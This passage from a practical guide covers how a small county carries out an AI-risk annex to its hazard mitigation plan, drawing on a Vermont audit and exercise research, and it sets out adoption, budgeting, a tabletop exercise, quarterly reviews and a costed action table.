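Researchers know much more about what hazard plans contain than about what governments do with them. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general was still urging FEMA to go ahead with a tool for tracking which mitigation actions communities had carried out (DHS OIG 2012).

The broadest evidence comes from *Local plan implementation* (Lyles, Berke and Smith, 2016), which assessed more than 100 local hazard plans. Governments had made moderate progress on the plans' policies, but the pace varied widely by policy type and state. The hazard plans were better coordinated with other plans led by emergency managers than with other agencies' plans. If the invented county followed that pattern, the warning messages, which the emergency manager controls, would be more likely to get done than new contract terms, which depend on the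 clerk and the vendors. These results don't show whether naming an owner or a deadline makes an action more likely to happen.

The Vermont State Auditor's *Vermont's State Hazard Mitigation Plan* (2024) suggests that naming a responsible organization for each action is not enough. Vermont's 2018 plan had 96 actions, each with a responsible organization, a timeline and possible funding, but by 2023 the state reported that it had completed 33% of them. It had completed 10 of the 24 priority actions (42%), which implies that it completed about 22 of the other 72 (31%). With numbers this small, that difference could be due to chance, and the priority label may have had no effect.

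Vermont had completed a similar share of its 2013 plan, so the pandemic doesn't explain the result. The auditor mostly blames a lack of leadership. A committee of senior officials was supposed to make sure that agencies carried out the actions. The emergency management division collected status updates in 2019 and 2020 that showed some actions were in trouble, but the auditor found no evidence that the committee discussed them or acted on them. Some members thought the job belonged to the emergency management division, which had no power to make other agencies act. Staff turnover made things worse, since several people who inherited actions couldn't answer questions about them.

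Organizations outside state government led seven of the 96 actions, and none were completed. If those seven had been as likely to be completed as the rest, the chance of all of them going unfinished would have been about one in 20.

The audit covers one state's plan, and some of the status reports were unreliable. The state had counted two actions as unfinished even though the staff responsible said the actions had achieved their purpose. A small county could do better, because the manager probably sees the water operator every week, or worse, because staff have little time to track actions. Still, the audit is a good reason to assign actions to people the commissioners can direct. When the county needs something from a vendor, the action should be a step the county itself can take. For example, the clerk can finish "The clerk asks the billing company in writing for 24-hour notice of security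 incidents by September 1" even if the company refuses.

### Adopting the plan and putting it in the budget

Formal adoption of a hazard plan authorizes the agencies in it to carry out their actions, and FEMA treats adoption as the start of that work. Governing bodies usually adopt a plan by resolution. If local law allows, FEMA also accepts council minutes or a consent agenda, in which members approve several routine items in one vote.

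The commissioners could adopt the AI annex in any of these ways, but they shouldn't use a consent agenda. Its convenience is that nobody has to discuss the item, and these commissioners need to know what they have agreed to. A short resolution would do:

> The commissioners adopt the AI annex and its action table. The person in each position listed in the table will complete the assigned actions by the dates shown. The emergency manager may spend up to $15,000 on a triggered action without a further vote and will report the spending at the next meeting. The commissioners will review the table in August, November, February and May.

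The county attorney should check the spending clause against state purchasing law. The $15,000 would be enough for the county to make a purchase like Alpena Township's modems without waiting for a monthly meeting.

The invented county's fiscal year starts on July 1, so the commissioners should adopt the annex in May and put its costs into the June budget. Staff time is harder to budget for than cash because the hours come out of other work, and the commissioners should say which work can wait. FEMA's handbook suggests using work plans and job descriptions. This also helps when someone leaves, because the next water operator would find the drills in the job description.

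The county should also copy the relevant pages into other plans. Franklin County, Pennsylvania, which FEMA's handbook presents as a model, added information from its hazard plan to the emergency operations plans of the county, its towns and its school districts, and to its emergency services department's strategic plan. These are all emergency management plans, which fits the pattern Lyles and colleagues found. For AI shocks, links to purchasing, payroll and the water system's operating manual are harder to make but more useful.

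Some rural counties have no other plans, but every county passes a budget, renews contracts and hires people, and can build the plan's actions into that work. For example, the payroll fallback can go in the payroll procedures, and the vendor questions in the folder the clerk opens at each contract renewal. A few of the people Riley and colleagues interviewed suggested an ordinance that ties related plans together. That seems like too much for a county with only one or two plans, where a line in the budget would do more.

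### A two-hour tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do in an emergency. This lets them rehearse plans and roles without the logistics of a full-scale drill, as *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* explains. The county still needs the pump drill to find equipment problems such as a sticking valve, but the tabletop tests things the drill can't, such as who makes decisions and who pays.

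Six people attend the session: the emergency manager, the clerk, the water operator, the dispatcher, the sheriff and one commissioner. A neighboring county's emergency manager runs it, and the invented county does the same for its neighbor.

| Minutes | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | The neighbor reads the scenario. It is 8 a.m., two days before payday. An overnight software update has failed, email is down and payroll won't open. Pump readings stopped at 5 a.m. with the tank two-thirds full |
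| 10 to 35 | Each person says what they would do in the next hour, using only the printed annex. The group should work out that the tank will be empty at about 2:20 p.m. |
| 35 to 60 | The water operator is out of state. The real operator stays silent while the others try to follow the page on running the pump |
| 60 to 80 | The vendor says payroll will take three weeks. The clerk's contact at the bank has left, and the new one has never heard of the agreement |
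| 80 to 95 | Somebody dials every number on the contact list |
| 95 to 120 | Each person names one thing that failed. The group chooses three to fix and gives each an owner and a date |

The meeting takes 12 staff hours, and running the neighbor's exercise takes about 6 more, so the cost is $720.

Two hours may be too short for the county's exercise. One program in the review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* concluded that two hours was too short for its tabletop to be really effective, although the tabletop still exposed major gaps. Organizers of an Irish exercise in the same review warned against testing too many things at once, so the county's exercise has one cause and two effects, and a separate drill covers false notices.

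There is better evidence that exercises help people learn than that they help people perform in real emergencies. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research credits exercises with improving participants' knowledge and confidence and with finding gaps in plans. Few studies have looked at real emergencies afterward. The research is also of low quality, with only six of the 15 studies reviewed giving enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* covers a situation closer to a small county's and found that knowledge scores rose after the program among nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals in poorly served areas.

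In March 2017, health services in Manchester, England, held a tabletop and a live exercise on mass casualties, one of them based partly on a suicide bombing. Two months later, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, putting that preparation to an unplanned test. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed the health workers who responded. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared than those who had not, and said the recent practice had helped them follow the plan, adapt it and support colleagues who had missed the exercises.

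This is weaker than the "strong objective evidence" Skryabina and colleagues call it, because the survey had 86 replies and measured how prepared people felt, not how well they treated patients. The conditions were also close to the most favorable possible, since the exercise was recent and its scenario closely resembled the attack. A county that practices once and faces a different failure six years later should expect much less benefit, which is a reason to repeat the exercise every year and to start with the risk at the top of the list.

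Researchers disagree about whether exercises find the gaps in a plan. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants rated them lowest on finding gaps, though the exercises did seem to help build relationships. People who wrote a plan may not notice what they left out, so it helps to have an outsider run the meeting. Gaps also need to be fixed once they are found. Skryabina and colleagues note that health services repeatedly identify the same lessons, which suggests that they often don't act on them.

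### A review every three months

FEMA's sample schedule has the emergency manager check on actions twice a year, evaluate the plan once a year and update it every five years. Waiting for the five-year update would be a mistake with AI. Updates may not help much either, since researchers who compared successive plans from 84 southeastern jurisdictions found that most had improved little. If a vendor adds an AI feature at a random time, the average wait until the next review is half the interval between reviews, or 30 months on a five-year cycle and about six weeks on a quarterly one.

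The planning committee's four members can do this in 45 minutes in August, February and May, with the tabletop taking the place of the November review. The three meetings cost 9 staff hours, or $360. FEMA advises adding such reviews to meetings that already happen. A 2026 progress form from SIMPCO, a regional planning body based in Sioux City, Iowa, has some good questions, including whether the cost and timeline estimates were accurate. The county needs only five:

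1. Which actions were due, and where is the proof?
2. Did any trigger go off, and was it a false alarm?
3. Has any owner left or changed jobs?
4. Has any vendor added AI, changed its terms or come up for renewal?
5. Has a failure somewhere else shown that one of our numbers is wrong? Lancaster's 22-day recovery, for example, raised the payroll shortfall by a week.

Collecting updates was not enough in Vermont, so the meeting has to end in decisions. Each late action gets a new date, a new owner or a written reason for dropping it, and no action gets a new date more than once. The emergency manager then reads the decisions aloud at the next commissioners' meeting so that they go into the minutes.

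Recording why an action was deleted helps later planners decide whether to revive it. A plan from SMCOG, a council of governments in southwest Missouri, has a table of 13 actions that Polk County, two of its towns and a school district deleted. Nine of them, including the action to connect the hazard plan with other plans, are marked "No reason given". The next planner can't tell whether the idea was bad, the money ran out or the action was forgotten. The school district dropped a backup generator because of cost, so a successor knows to try again if a grant becomes available.

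### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organizations write some plans to convince people that they control dangers they can't control. He calls these "fantasy documents". For example, the U.S. Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, with lines of command and replacements for managers who died. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write the letters. Clarke's other examples include plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and for cleaning up an enormous oil spill.

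Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, explains that planners make a rare disaster look manageable by treating it like a common one. Electric utilities often deal with storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on storm plans that had worked. A county that uses flood-planning methods to prepare for AI failures may likewise make an unfamiliar risk look familiar without becoming any readier for it.

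Guillén notes that Clarke wavers over whether such plans have no effect or do harm, and suspects they do harm, because people become less vigilant when they believe somebody has a plan. In the invented county, the commissioners might put off buying a second pump because the annex has a page about pumping by hand.

Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often write them to prove that they have "done something". Officials could easily write the notes from a tabletop exercise for the same reason.

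The usual reply is that planning is useful even when the plan is not, because people meet each other and settle hard questions before they are under pressure. Research on exercises gives this some support, since exercises seem to build relationships. In the University of Kansas interview where he compared hazard plans to homework, Lyles also said that the assignment "could be great for helping students learn". Clarke doesn't claim that all planning is useless. According to Guillén, he describes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

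The reply applies only to people who took part in the planning. If a consultant wrote the annex and the clerk first saw it at the commissioners' meeting, the county has gained no contacts and settled nothing. It also loses contacts when people change jobs.

Nobody could test Clarke's examples, such as delivering mail after a nuclear war, but the county can test most of its actions. The water operator, for instance, can run the pump by hand on an ordinary day. If the county can't demonstrate a promise in this way, it should remove the promise or admit the limit, as Clarke also recommends. The annex should therefore include a short paragraph stating that the county can't run the pump by hand for more than about three weeks, replace 300 jobs, or prove that a video is fake.

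### Signs that a plan is failing

A new town manager or a state reviewer can check an AI annex for these signs in about half an hour:

- **An action has no owner, or the owner's job is vacant.** Call the owners and ask what they are supposed to do. If they don't know, the county has the problem that the Vermont auditor found.
- **The text would fit any county.** Swap in a neighbor's name and see whether anything becomes false.
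- **Nobody has finished an action in a year.** Most of the invented county's actions take less than two working days, so lack of time is not the whole explanation. Cut the list to one action and give it to somebody else.
- **A serious risk has no action.** Vermont's 2023 plan moved infectious disease from 13th to 8th in its ranking of hazards but had no action aimed at it.
- **Every action is waiting for a grant.** At least one should need only staff time.
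- **The date of the last test is blank.** So is the fallback, for practical purposes.

A single sign is a reason to fix the affected entry. Three or more suggest that the county wrote the annex as a formality, and it would be better to start again with water and payroll.

### The invented county's action table

The one-page table has one action for each of the five ranked risks, and a copy goes on the wall of the clerk's office. The hours come from the county's earlier estimates, except for the payroll action, which is based on an assumed 2 hours to arrange the bank agreement and 2 hours for each test of the backup. The emergency manager's share, including the exercise and the reviews, is about 28 hours a year, or less than 3% of a half-time job.

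| Action | Owner (stand-in) | Deadline | Trigger and response | Staff hours | Yearly cost | Paid from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the pump by hand twice a year | Water operator (retired operator) | July 31 and January 31 | No pump readings for 2 hours: start the pump by hand within 4 hours | 12 | $1,080 | Water fund |
| Write the alert messages, agree on a backup sender, list trusted residents and hold a false-notice drill | Emergency manager (dispatcher) | June 30 | Two reports of a notice the county didn't send: post a correction within 30 minutes | 14 | $560 | Emergency management budget |
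| Ask the five largest employers for headcounts | Emergency manager (clerk) | First week of each quarter, from July | The center has 30 fewer people than a year ago: meet the site manager and alert the state workforce agency | 8 | $320 | Emergency management budget |
| Get the bank's written agreement to repeat last month's payroll, and restore a file from backup twice a year | Clerk (deputy clerk) | June 30; restores by July 31 and January 31 | Payroll is down at noon two days before payday: the bank repeats the payments | 6 | $240 | Clerk's budget |
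| Print the contact and contract list, and start the call-back rule | Clerk (emergency manager) | May 31 | Any request to change a vendor's bank details: call the printed number before paying | 10 | $400 | Clerk's budget |
| **Five actions** | | | | **50** | **$2,600** | |
| Tabletop exercise | Emergency manager | November | | 18 | $720 | Emergency management budget |
| Three reviews | Emergency manager | August, February and May | | 9 | $360 | Each department |
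| **Total for the year** | | | | **77** | **$3,680** | |
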